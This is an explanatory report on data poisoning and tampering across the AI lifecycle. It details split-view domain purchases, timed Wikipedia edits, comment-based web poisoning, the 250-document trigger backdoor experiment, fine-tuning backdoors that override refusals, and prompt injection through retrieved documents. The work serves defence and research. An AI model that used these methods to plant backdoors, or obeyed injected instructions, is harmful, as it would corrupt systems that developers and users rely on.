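# Securing AI data storage and pipelines against poisoning and tampering

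## The data an AI system depends on and how it can be attacked

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It acquires its behaviour through training rather than from rules written by a programmer. During training, a computation adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's predictions fit a large store of text. Anyone who can alter that text can therefore alter how the finished system behaves. *AI Data Security* (2025) is based on this premise. The US National Security Agency (NSA) published this guidance with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and security agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Stored data also matters after training, since many deployed models search a collection of documents before they answer, and some keep notes from one task to the next.

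### One model through six stages

NSA divides the life of an AI system into six stages, taken from a risk framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): Plan and Design, Collect and Process Data, Build and Use Model, Verify and Validate, Deploy and Use, and Operate and Monitor. Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example to follow through these stages. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in detail in *Olmo 3* how they made the models, and they released the training data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents a newer, similarly open release, but most developers disclose far less. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored 41 model releases on what their developers disclosed about pretraining, the first and largest training stage. For 27 of the releases,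 the developers had published the weights without the full training materials. They adequately disclosed how much data they used for 23 of these, but how they acquired it for only five.

**Plan and Design.** Before the team collects any text, it decides which sources to use and how to process them. For Olmo 3, these decisions became files containing recipes for mixing data and programs for processing it and removing duplicates. Someone who changes a recipe changes every dataset made from it without editing any documents.

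**Collect and Process Data.** The Olmo team drew on crawled web pages and on academic PDFs, which it converted to plain text. After cleaning, the pool held about 9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), from which the team sampled a pretraining corpus of about 5.9 trillion. The sampling favoured text that scored well on quality, and such a mix can include the same high-scoring document more than once.

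**Build and Use Model.** Pretraining is followed by a shorter run on 100 billion tokens of selected material, such as mathematics and code, and another on long documents. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. The model learns first from example answers, then from pairs of answers in which one is better than the other, and finally from tasks on which it earns a reward for good answers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) estimates, at four bytes per token, that the pretraining text for the smaller Olmo 3 model fills 23.7 terabytes and the post-training data 180 gigabytes, which is less than one per cent as much and would fit on a laptop.

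The timetable also matters for security. Pretraining the larger model took about six weeks, and the stored corpus had to stay unchanged throughout because the machines kept reading from it. Post-training took about nine days, during which the team ran each step repeatedly with different settings. Between steps, the model sits in storage as a checkpoint, a saved version from which the next step starts. If someone swaps one checkpoint for another, all later training builds on the substitute.

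**Verify and Validate.** Developers use test sets to choose which version of a model to keep and to decide whether it is fit for release. The results are unreliable if the answers have leaked into the training data, so the Olmo team wrote software to find and remove overlaps. An attacker who can edit a test set could hide damage to a model. NSA wants testing repeated whenever new data or user feedback enters the model, and it wants that data given the same protection as the training set.

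**Deploy and Use.** Suppose a company installs Olmo 3 as an assistant for its staff. It will probably add a retrieval store, a collection of documents that the system searches for passages to give the model along with the user's question. A new document can change the assistant's answers as soon as it is in the store, without any training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, notes that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in a retrieved document can work as a command. The danger is greater if the assistant is an agent, which can act on its own by running programs or sending messages. Agents may also keep a memory, and a bad entry there can affect tasks long after the one that produced it.

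**Operate and Monitor.** Logs record what users asked and what the system did. Investigators need them after an incident, and an insider who can edit them can hide evidence of wrongdoing. Developers also use some of this data for training. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how outsiders could exploit this by coaxing a model into biased answers, rewarding those answers with a "thumbs up", and waiting for the developer to train on the ratings.

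*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) classifies attackers partly by what they can write to. The table shows which attackers can write to each store.

| Stored data | Who can write to it | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes and processing code | The developer's engineers; maintainers of any outside software they use | Every dataset made with them |
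| Raw web text | Anyone who publishes a page that the crawler visits | The filtered corpus |
| Filtered corpus | Staff and programs with write permission | What the model learns in pretraining |
| Example answers, preferences and graded tasks | Staff, contractors, users who give feedback, other models that generate examples | How the model answers and what it refuses |
| Saved model versions | Training programs; engineers with access to the storage | All later training and the product itself |
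| Test sets | Authors of public benchmarks; the developer's evaluation staff | The choice of version and the decision to release |
| Retrieval store | Employees; outsiders whose pages, emails or tickets the system takes in | Answers from that moment on |
| Agent memory | The agent, and indirectly the author of anything it reads | The agent's later actions |
| Logs | The running system; operators with privileged access | Investigation, recovery, sometimes new training data |

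### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security distinguishes three properties that an attacker can violate. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. A rival who copies a developer's preference dataset violates it. Integrity means that nobody has changed the data without authorisation. An employee violates it by swapping the labels in that dataset, so that the worse answer in each pair counts as the better one. Availability means that the data is there when people need it. An attacker who deletes the dataset just before a training run violates it.

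Poisoning and tampering are attacks on data integrity, and the harm they do is unusually hard to undo. A developer can quickly restore a deleted file from a backup, but restoring altered data does not change a model that has already learned from it.

Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity is also the most neglected of the three. Companies work to prevent outages because outages cost them revenue, and the research organisation RAND has published a framework against the theft of model weights, but Banerjee and Aarne found nothing equivalent for integrity. They are arguing for government action and may overstate the neglect a little, since much of the NSA guidance concerns integrity. A developer also can't protect integrity while ignoring confidentiality. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an intruder who can read the filtering code can write poisoned examples that the filter will pass.

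### The vocabulary of poisoning

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or changing data so that a system that learns from or retrieves it behaves as the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues use the term only for training data, while Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also apply it to retrieval stores, agent memory, test sets and logs. The wider definition is more practical here because the attacker's method is much the same for all of these targets.

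A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, which may be a phrase, an image or a circumstance. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of a classifier's training images and changed the labels on those images. The classifier learned to put any picture with the patch into the class the researchers had chosen.

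Researchers measure such attacks by the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the behaviour the attacker intended occurs. Studies define success differently. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested one backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They measured its success rate as the percentage of outputs with the trigger in which the model switched. A model that always switched to German would score 100 per cent, but anyone would notice the fault. They therefore also measured how often the model did not switch when there was no trigger, and how often it did not switch after a string that resembled the trigger. A high success rate indicates a working backdoor only if these two figures are also high.

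The amount of poison can also be measured in two ways, as a share of all training data (the poison rate) or as a number of documents. Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents of about 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. These made up 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion tokens used to train their largest model, which had 13 billion weights, and 0.0035 per cent of the training data for their smallest, which had 600 million. The poison rate differed more than twentyfold between the two models, although the attacker's work was the same.

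Attackers also differ in what they want. Some try to make a model worse overall. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues did this to a spam filter by feeding it spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to reject good messages. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning because it makes the system useless, although the attacker does this by corrupting data. It is fairly easy to notice because the usual measures of accuracy fall.

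Poisoning is much harder to catch when the attacker plants a single behaviour, such as a wrong answer to a few chosen inputs or a backdoor, and leaves everything else alone. The model will pass ordinary tests unless they happen to include one of those inputs or the backdoor's trigger. Cleaning the data also helps less. According to Vassilev and colleagues, it works best when the attacker controls a relatively large part of the training set, and a stealthy attacker does not need that much.

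Data theft is separate from poisoning and tampering because it does not change how the model behaves. A thief may copy the files or prompt a trained model until it repeats passages from its training text.

### Hashes, signatures, encryption and access control

A cryptographic hash is a short value that a program computes from a file and that in practice changes whenever the file does. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of a file containing only the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba. If someone capitalises the first letter, the hash begins 185f8db3. A user who recorded the first value and recomputes the hash before training sees the mismatch and rejects the file. This check fails if the attacker can also replace the recorded value. To prevent that, the owner can sign the hash with a secret key, which produces a digital signature that anyone can verify but only someone with the key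 can create. Encryption mainly protects confidentiality. It makes data unreadable to people who lack the key, but it does not stop a program that holds the key from writing bad data. Access control determines which people and programs may read or write a file, and it fails when an attacker takes over an account that has permission.

Hashes are also harder to use in AI work because legitimate processing constantly changes the data. When the Olmo team turns a PDF into text, removes duplicates and samples a mix, each step produces new files with new hashes, so the hash of the original PDF cannot be used to verify the text that reaches the model. Somebody has to record and check a new hash after each step. If an attacker alters a file before its new hash is recorded, the hash will match the altered file and later checks will not detect the change.

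### Publishing bad data and altering stored data

Developers and attackers face different problems depending on where bad data enters. The NSA distinguishes between problems before and after ingestion, when an organisation takes data in. The data must be sound when it arrives, and nobody must be able to corrupt it afterwards.

An attacker without access to the developer's systems can publish text on a web page or in a code repository and wait for the developer's crawler to collect it. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 2025 case in which a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that went into the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and could then get past the model's safety restrictions. But the attacker cannot control whether the text survives the filters, whether the developer selects it, or whether it has the intended effect.

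Some attackers change data that the developer already holds. They may be employees, intruders with stolen credentials, or suppliers of programs in the data pipeline, the chain of software and machines that collects, filters and delivers the data. They can choose which records to alter, and if they have access to a late enough stage of the pipeline, they can alter records after the filters have run.

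The hashes, signatures and access control described in the previous section protect against the person who alters stored files, provided that the developer checks the hashes and signatures before using the data. They don't protect against the person who poisons a page before the developer collects it. The page's hash will still match, a signature will cover the poisoned page along with everything else, and access control won't help because the attacker never touched the store. To stop this attacker, the developer has to judge the content or its source.

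It is not always clear whether an attack requires inside access. Banerjee and Aarne hold that poisoning post-training data mostly does, since most of that data is private. They also suspect that developers vet this data less strictly than web text, though they offer no measurements. But contractors often write the examples, and Souly and colleagues note that an adversary could infiltrate them, though they add that the feasibility of this is less well studied. Some post-training data, including Olmo 3's, is also public, and a team that downloads it relies on whoever hosts the files. If a retrieval store indexes incoming mail, an outsider can add a document by sending an email.

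Some large public image datasets contain only web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately, perhaps years after the curator made the list. Whoever controls an address in the meantime can change what it delivers. The attacker is still only publishing content, but a hash can reveal the change if the curator recorded one when making the list.

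## Poisoning public web datasets before they are collected

Most early research on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training set, and studied how much damage would follow. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider could get bad data into a real dataset, and found two cheap ways to do it. In split-view poisoning, the attacker buys expired web domains that a dataset still points to. In frontrunning, the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before someone makes a permanent copy of it.

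### Buying the domains behind a dataset

LAION-400M is one of the image datasets that provide web addresses rather than the images themselves. Its roughly 400 million images would take up a lot of storage, and many are copyrighted or show private individuals, so the curators published a list of each image's address and caption.

Registrars only lease domain names, so if the owner of a website on the list later stops paying, anybody can take over the name once the lease runs out. The new owner can then serve any picture at the old address, and everyone who downloads the dataset from then on will receive that picture with the original caption. This is called "split-view" because the curator and the downloader see different things at the same address. The new owner doesn't need to know who will download the dataset or when, but can't change the captions or add new addresses to the list.

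Carlini and colleagues measured how much of each dataset was for sale by looking up every domain in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar was also offering it for sale. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or of COYO-700M, a similar dataset. The table shows the share that $1,000 would have bought of each of the ten datasets they studied, and whether users could check the images against a cryptographic hash by the time the final version of the paper appeared in 2024.

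| Dataset | Images (millions) | Released | Share buyable for $1,000 | Image hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | 2022 | at least 0.01% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2,266 | 2022 | at least 0.02% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 1,272 | 2022 | at least 0.02% | Added after the warning |
| COYO-700M | 747 | 2022 | at least 0.10% | Only a looser "perceptual" hash |
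| LAION-400M | 408 | 2021 | at least 0.05% | Added after the warning |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 | 2021 | at least 0.12% | Added after the warning |
| CC-3M | 3.3 | 2018 | at least 0.08% | Added after the warning |
| VGG Face | 2.6 | 2015 | at least 0.17% | None |
| FaceScrub | 0.10 | 2014 | at least 0.61% | Already present |
| PubFig | 0.06 | 2010 | at least 0.32% | Already present |

Older lists tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but a new list can be exposed too. The researchers checked COYO-700M on the day it was released and found that 0.1 per cent of its images were already on expired domains, which could be bought for less than $1,000 in total. Its curators had spent nearly a year collecting the images, long enough for some of the domains collected first to expire.

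The attack only matters if people still download these datasets from the original addresses. To find out, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived over a year. They answered every image request with a "not found" error, so downloaders skipped the image as if the domain were still expired. They offered to return any domain to an owner who had let it lapse by accident. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 per cent of that dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests to them. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, a talk about the study, Carlini said that anyone who had downloaded one of the datasets in that time had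 trusted him not to poison them.

In a separate experiment, the team tested whether such an attack would change a model, using its own copy of LAION-400M. For each target, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, all on domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. They then trained a model that matches pictures to text. The attack made the model put 60 per cent of ten target pictures in the wrong category. It also made the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag about 90 per cent of another ten, all harmless, as unsafe. These rates are rough because they come from a single training run and 20 pictures, but they show that an attacker who cannot change the captions can still succeed by choosing domains whose captions already suit the purpose.

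To check whether someone had already done this, Carlini and colleagues also searched for domains that had changed owners and begun serving different images. They found one in CC-3M, whose new owner was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains that hosted at least one changed image. An attacker who altered a few images on an obscure domain could have escaped notice.

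### What hashes catch and what they discard

A hash check would stop an attacker who buys a domain if the curator listed a hash for each image and the download program discarded any file that didn't match. But it would also discard many good images, because websites often resize, crop and re-encode their pictures, and each of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues compared the original CC-3M files from 2018 with a fresh download from 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of these had the same hash. A strict check would therefore have discarded 62 per cent of the images still online. Nearly all of these changes were probably harmless, because the search for hijacked domains in the same dataset had found only the advertiser.

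A perceptual hash, such as the one included in COYO-700M, stays nearly the same when a picture is resized or compressed, so using it would keep more of the data. However, an attacker can craft a malicious picture whose perceptual hash matches the original's, so the hash protects better against accidental changes than against deliberate ones.

A hash check stops split-view poisoning, but hardly anyone was running one. The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2024 security conference complained that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, and the researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked it. Even FaceScrub and PubFig, which came with hashes, gained little from them, because only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them.

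As the table shows, six of the ten datasets added hashes of their images after the researchers wrote to the maintainers, which left only COYO-700M and VGG Face without a cryptographic check. The researchers also added a verification option to img2dataset, the tool that had generated about three quarters of the traffic to their domains. But the maintainers of LAION-400M made the hashes optional because many users prefer the larger dataset. Published hashes protect only the people who use them. Three more datasets, MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, were released without hashes after the first version of the paper.

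*DataComp* (2023) describes a dataset that includes a SHA-256 hash for every image, labeled as a safeguard against data poisoning. The danger that the hash addresses remains because, as *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) explains, the curators released the 12.8 billion samples as addresses and metadata, so every user has to fetch the images from the live web.

Since the study, LAION's maintainers have withdrawn LAION-5B, the five-billion-image collection that contains the three largest datasets in the table, after the discovery of links to suspected child sexual abuse material. The cleaned replacement, released in 2024, holds about 5.5 billion pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). It is still a list of addresses, and many of them no longer work. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image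 Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sampled from a subset of the replacement and had to test each link first because a large portion were dead. Some dead links will be on domains that are for sale, though others may be dead only because the owner deleted the picture.

Researchers were still rebuilding datasets from lists of links in 2026. For *Theia* (2026), a team needed 100,000 pictures from Incidents1M, a collection of disaster images that its curators distribute as a list of links. The download program saved a picture only once it had arrived complete, and tried another link whenever one failed. This kept out truncated files and error pages, but an intact picture from a domain's new owner would have passed the same test, which didn't check whether the picture was the original.

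Curators can avoid the problem if they have the right to distribute the files themselves. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a paper presenting a dataset of dog-waste photographs, recommends storage systems that use a file's hash as its address. If the contents change, the address changes, so nobody can replace a picture unnoticed. Curators rarely have this option for datasets of billions of images that belong to other people.

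Users also have to trust the list. An attacker who took over a maintainer's account could send one user a list with different addresses and matching hashes, and every check would pass. Carlini and colleagues propose a public log of each dataset's addresses, captions and hashes, similar to the logs browsers use to detect fraudulent website certificates. Users could then confirm that they had all received the same list.

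### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Frontrunning may require control of a website for only a few minutes. Wikipedia forbids crawlers to copy the live site and instead publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, known as dumps. Volunteers undo about half of the bad edits within five minutes. But if the dump program copies an article before they undo a bad edit, the bad text stays in the dump even after the live article is corrected, and any developer who trains on that dump will train on the bad text.

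Wikipedia's dumps were predictable, so an attacker could time edits to be captured in them. Edits made at random times would almost always miss. In 2022 the English Wikipedia produced dumps on the 1st and 20th of each month, displayed their progress publicly, and processed articles in a fixed order at a fairly steady speed. Carlini and colleagues could usually use the record of earlier dumps to predict when the program would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes.

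They then estimated how many bad edits would get through. An edit succeeds if the attacker makes it before the program reads the article and no volunteer undoes it in between. The exact reading time was unknown, so the researchers used an interval around it. They counted an edit as too late if it came after the interval began, and they gave volunteers until the interval ended to undo it. Both choices lower the estimate. To measure how quickly volunteers undo edits, they used 18 months of actual edits and identified reversals by the phrases that editors typically leave in their comments. They found that 6.5 per cent of edits, averaged over all articles, would have ended up in the dump with the best choice of timing.

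The researchers describe this figure as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, but they concede that nobody is likely to reach it. Their calculation ignores Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its blocking of vandals, and it uses the best timing, chosen with hindsight. The figure is easier to interpret as the chance, about one in 15, that one well-timed edit to a randomly chosen article survives. An attacker who tried the same article repeatedly would have a better chance. The researchers never tested the estimate with real edits because they did not want to harm Wikipedia.

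Smaller Wikipedias were often easier targets. When the calculation was repeated for 35 other languages, an attacker would have done better in 22 of them than in English. The estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2. A smaller encyclopedia takes less time to copy, so the timing is easier to predict. This matters because developers of multilingual models tend to rely on Wikipedia more than developers of English ones.

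Carlini and colleagues propose two defences. Wikipedia could copy articles into each dump in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep a bad edit in place throughout the copying to be sure of success. If volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism and the copying lasts 24 hours, a single bad edit would miss the dump for about 90 per cent of articles. Wikipedia could also hold each finished dump for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make during that time. Editors would catch 90 per cent of bad edits within a day, compared with 50 per cent within five minutes. Holding the dump seems better, because a patient attacker can defeat random ordering by restoring the edit from new accounts. Neither defence helps with an article that nobody watches, or with a false statement that looks plausible to a human editor.

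Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but its public notices do not show that it has adopted either defence. A Wikimedia task log (2026) records a January decision to stop the mid-month dump and publish files from a new export system alongside the old ones. The old system still produces the standard file of article texts. In *SQL metadata files problem*, The Anome complained about missing database files and was told that they now come out once a month, on the 1st. Wikimedia's download page also describes the snapshots as monthly. An attacker therefore has half as many opportunities a year, but the date is still public. The timing measurements are from 2022 and may not hold for the new system.

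### Comments on other people's pages

Hashes and delayed snapshots do little to protect the text that makes up most of a language model's pretraining data. Developers take much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive that adds roughly two billion web pages a month. A changed hash usually means only that the page was updated, and no trusted original exists to compare it with. Delaying a snapshot helps when moderators can remove malicious edits first, but no one moderates the web as a whole.

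In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the web text collected for training an outsider could reach by posting comments. They scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent. To avoid vandalising real sites, they replaced the comments in saved copies of these pages with test text, then ran the copies through the software that prepares data for models such as Olmo 3. The test text survived conversion to plain text on 71.9 per cent of the pages. Successive filters for form, language and quality then let through 28.8, 40.4 and 47.1 per cent of what reached them, or about 5.5 per cent overall. Multiplying these rates gives about a 0.13 per cent chance that an outsider could get a comment into the training data through a randomly chosen crawled page.

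Graf and colleagues point out that this is more than the 0.067 per cent of documents that Wikipedia contributes to Olmo 3's data pool, although an attacker would have to comment on every page that allows comments to reach it. A smaller attack is more worrying. If 250 poisoned documents are enough for a backdoor, as the experiment by Souly and colleagues suggests, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The true number is probably higher, because Graf and colleagues counted every page with a comment section as open to the attacker, whereas many sites require an account or delete spam.

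They also tested whether such comments influence a model by training small models on web text containing a very small amount of invented opinion that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models came to prefer the favoured company. Post-training on clean example answers then removed much of the effect. About 40 per cent of it remained in a model with 65 million weights, and less than 15 per cent in one with 709 million. Extrapolating from models this small would be risky, but the result is a reason not to assume that whatever enters pretraining will show up in the finished assistant.

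Graf and colleagues also tried to get poisoned content into datasets through automatically placed advertisements, but this failed because the advertisements' content does not appear in the plain text that developers extract from crawled pages.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

People often cite three incidents as proof that AI models are already being poisoned through the public web. Showing that an incident poisoned a model requires evidence that a developer trained on the text and that the training changed the model. A chatbot that repeats a page may have just found it through a web search, which doesn't change the model's weights.

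People easily mistake a chatbot's use of search results for the effects of training. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. Despite the post's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the ranking through search, because developers don't collect a page, train a large model on it and release the result within a day.

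Banerjee and Aarne present Pliny the Liberator's poisoning of DeepSeek R1 as established fact, but their only source is *Poison in the Pipeline*, a blog post by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025). Pliny had published a repository of jailbreaks, prompts that make models ignore their safety rules, for more than 25 models. Later, a prompt that mentioned Pliny and the jailbreaks got DeepSeek R1 to drop its restrictions, although the model had no internet access. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek must have trained the model on the repository.

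The repository was public, and DeepSeek may well have trained on it, given how much public code developers collect, but the post contains no training data and no confirmation from DeepSeek. Even if R1 did learn from the repository, that would not show that the repository caused the behaviour. The model could have picked up Pliny's reputation from social media or news articles, or it may simply have been easy to jailbreak. A fair test would replace Pliny's name with an invented one, and would try the same prompt on a similar model trained without the repository, but the post reports neither comparison. Until someone makes them, it is better to describe the case as a successful jailbreak with a plausible but unproven link to training data.

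**Poison Fountain.** In January 2026, a group of people who said they worked in the AI industry asked website owners to help them sabotage it. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), owners were to link to pages deliberately filled with errors, in the hope that AI companies' crawlers would collect the pages and developers would train on them. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* quotes a report by the technology news site The Register that the 250-document experiment had inspired the campaign. The Register's anonymous informant worked for a large US technology company. In *Poison Fountain*, an online discussion of the project, one participant thought it was meant to make AI companies pay for data, while another thought it was simply an attempt to hold AI back.

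All of this is evidence that the campaign asked people to publish bad text. It does not show that crawlers saved the pages, that the text got through any developer's filters, or that a model became worse. The study that inspired the campaign also had a different aim. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a single backdoor, which does not indicate how much bad text it would take to make a model worse at everything.

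**The Pravda network** is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. Earlier investigations by several groups found that chatbots were retrieving its articles through web search and using them in their answers. A developer can prevent this by blocking the network's domains from the chatbot's searches, but removing the influence of an article that a model has already learned from is much harder. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), investigated whether models had learned from the network's articles.

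DFRLab found that Common Crawl, an archive from which many developers draw, held about 40,000 English-language pages from the Pravda network by November 2025, compared with 37 a year earlier. The sites made their pages easier to collect by giving crawlers a complete directory of them. DFRLab could not test whether any model had trained on the text. The lab used Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model whose training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed.

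It could test older propaganda by giving the model the first sentence of an article and checking whether the model continued it word for word. The model reproduced almost all of a January 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The match is good evidence that Meta trained on the text, though its copy may have come from elsewhere on the web. It does not show that the model would present the story as true to a user who asked about Ukraine.

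DFRLab's other results suggest that a page's presence in the archive only weakly predicts whether a model learns its content. Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian influence campaign known as Doppelgänger, but the lab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Common Crawl had saved only empty pages for many articles from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media, because those pages load their text with a script and Common Crawl's program does not run scripts. Press releases on the same network did not depend on a script, and the model could reproduce one of them almost exactly.

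DFRLab writes that training data "has already been compromised" and that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models. Its RT result supports the claim that propaganda gets into training data. The prediction about Pravda goes further than the evidence, since 40,000 pages are a tiny part of the archive and nobody has yet compared models trained with and without them. Still, removing the pages would take a developer little work, and DFRLab sensibly recommends that developers audit archives such as Common Crawl before training. Developers can exclude the network's own sites with a list of known domains, but to catch the same claims in comments on ordinary news pages, they would have to recognise them from the text itself.

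## The 250-document experiment on pretraining

The figure of 250 documents comes from an experiment that Souly and colleagues published in October 2025. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich. Earlier experiments had let the attacker poison a fixed share of the training data, such as the 0.1 per cent that Zhang and colleagues used in 2024. For a large model like Olmo 3, which trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, even 0.1 per cent would be about 3.5 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. They tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would work regardless of the amount of clean text in the training data.

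### Training 72 models

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They gave each model about 20 tokens of text per weight, the ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. The largest model read 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, so the smallest dataset held 6 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They ran each of the 24 resulting combinations three times because training results vary by chance.

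The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever its prompt contained a particular trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, the trigger, and several hundred random tokens. The team chose gibberish partly because it can be measured during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests can be measured only after the model has learned to refuse them. Smaller, separate experiments used a backdoor that switches from English to German.

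Souly and colleagues calculated their poison rates from an average of 1,680 tokens per document, or 420,000 tokens for 250 documents. But their recipe seems to produce documents of about 800 tokens, because it adds an average of 650 random tokens to a short passage of text. The models may have split the gibberish into more tokens than the program that generated it did, but the paper does not explain the difference. If the shorter length is correct, the poison rates would roughly halve, while the number of documents would stay the same.

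To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 test excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity measures how hard each token is to predict from the text before it, so random text scores high. They considered the attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because by then the text had visibly degraded.

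Models of all four sizes learned the backdoor from 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. No model learned it from 100 documents. Charts in Anthropic's summary of the study show that the smallest model was the slowest to learn from 250 documents. Its perplexity increase ended at about 240, while the larger models reached between 400 and 520. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after reading roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. Since the team tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents, the true minimum for the larger models may be a good deal lower than 250.

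### Why clean data did not dilute the poison

Adding clean documents to a dataset weakens poison only if they undo some of what the poisoned documents teach. They do little of this when the trigger is an unusual phrase, because ordinary text almost never contains it and so provides almost no examples of what should normally follow. Adding more ordinary text makes the poison rarer without counteracting it.

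Souly and colleagues suggest another explanation, that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution. Their main comparison can't separate the two explanations because model size and dataset size grew together. The extra runs help because they kept model size fixed. The 600-million-parameter model started producing gibberish after a similar number of poisoned documents whether its dataset held 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens.

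The experiments with the German backdoor had a similar result. The team continued training Pythia, a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion weights, at poison rates between 0.1 and 5 per cent. Models trained on the same number of poisoned samples switched language about equally often, whatever the rate. However, the attack needed more samples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples that the computer processes before each adjustment of the weights. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

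The number of poisoned samples needed can be nearly constant without always being 250. In another test, the team fed Pythia fully poisoned batches a quarter of the way through its training, halfway through, and near the end. The model learned the German switch after about four batches each time, so the amount of clean text it had already read hardly mattered. But four batches of 1,024 samples contain about 4,000 poisoned samples, many of which were probably wasted because they were packed so tightly.

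The result means that collecting more text does not protect a developer against this kind of backdoor. It may even help the attacker, who needs the same number of documents but has more websites to place them on.

### Fine-tuning and further clean training

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger came after the request. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack worked about equally well whether the rest of the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples. They also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the model switch language in more than 80 per cent of its responses to prompts with the trigger, in datasets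 of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

The researchers fitted curves to these results in which the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, so it barely increases. They warn that other formulas would fit too. The training settings mattered more than dataset size. When the team cut the learning rate, which controls how far each batch moves the weights, to a sixteenth, the number of examples needed to pass 80 per cent rose from 20 to 90.

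Clean data had a much larger effect when it came after the poison. In the Llama experiments, the researchers trained on all the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 clean ones, which brought the attack success rate close to zero. In Pythia, at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining weakened the German backdoor only slowly and also made it more precise. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched language on phrases that only resembled the trigger, and further clean training largely stopped this. A tester would then be less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

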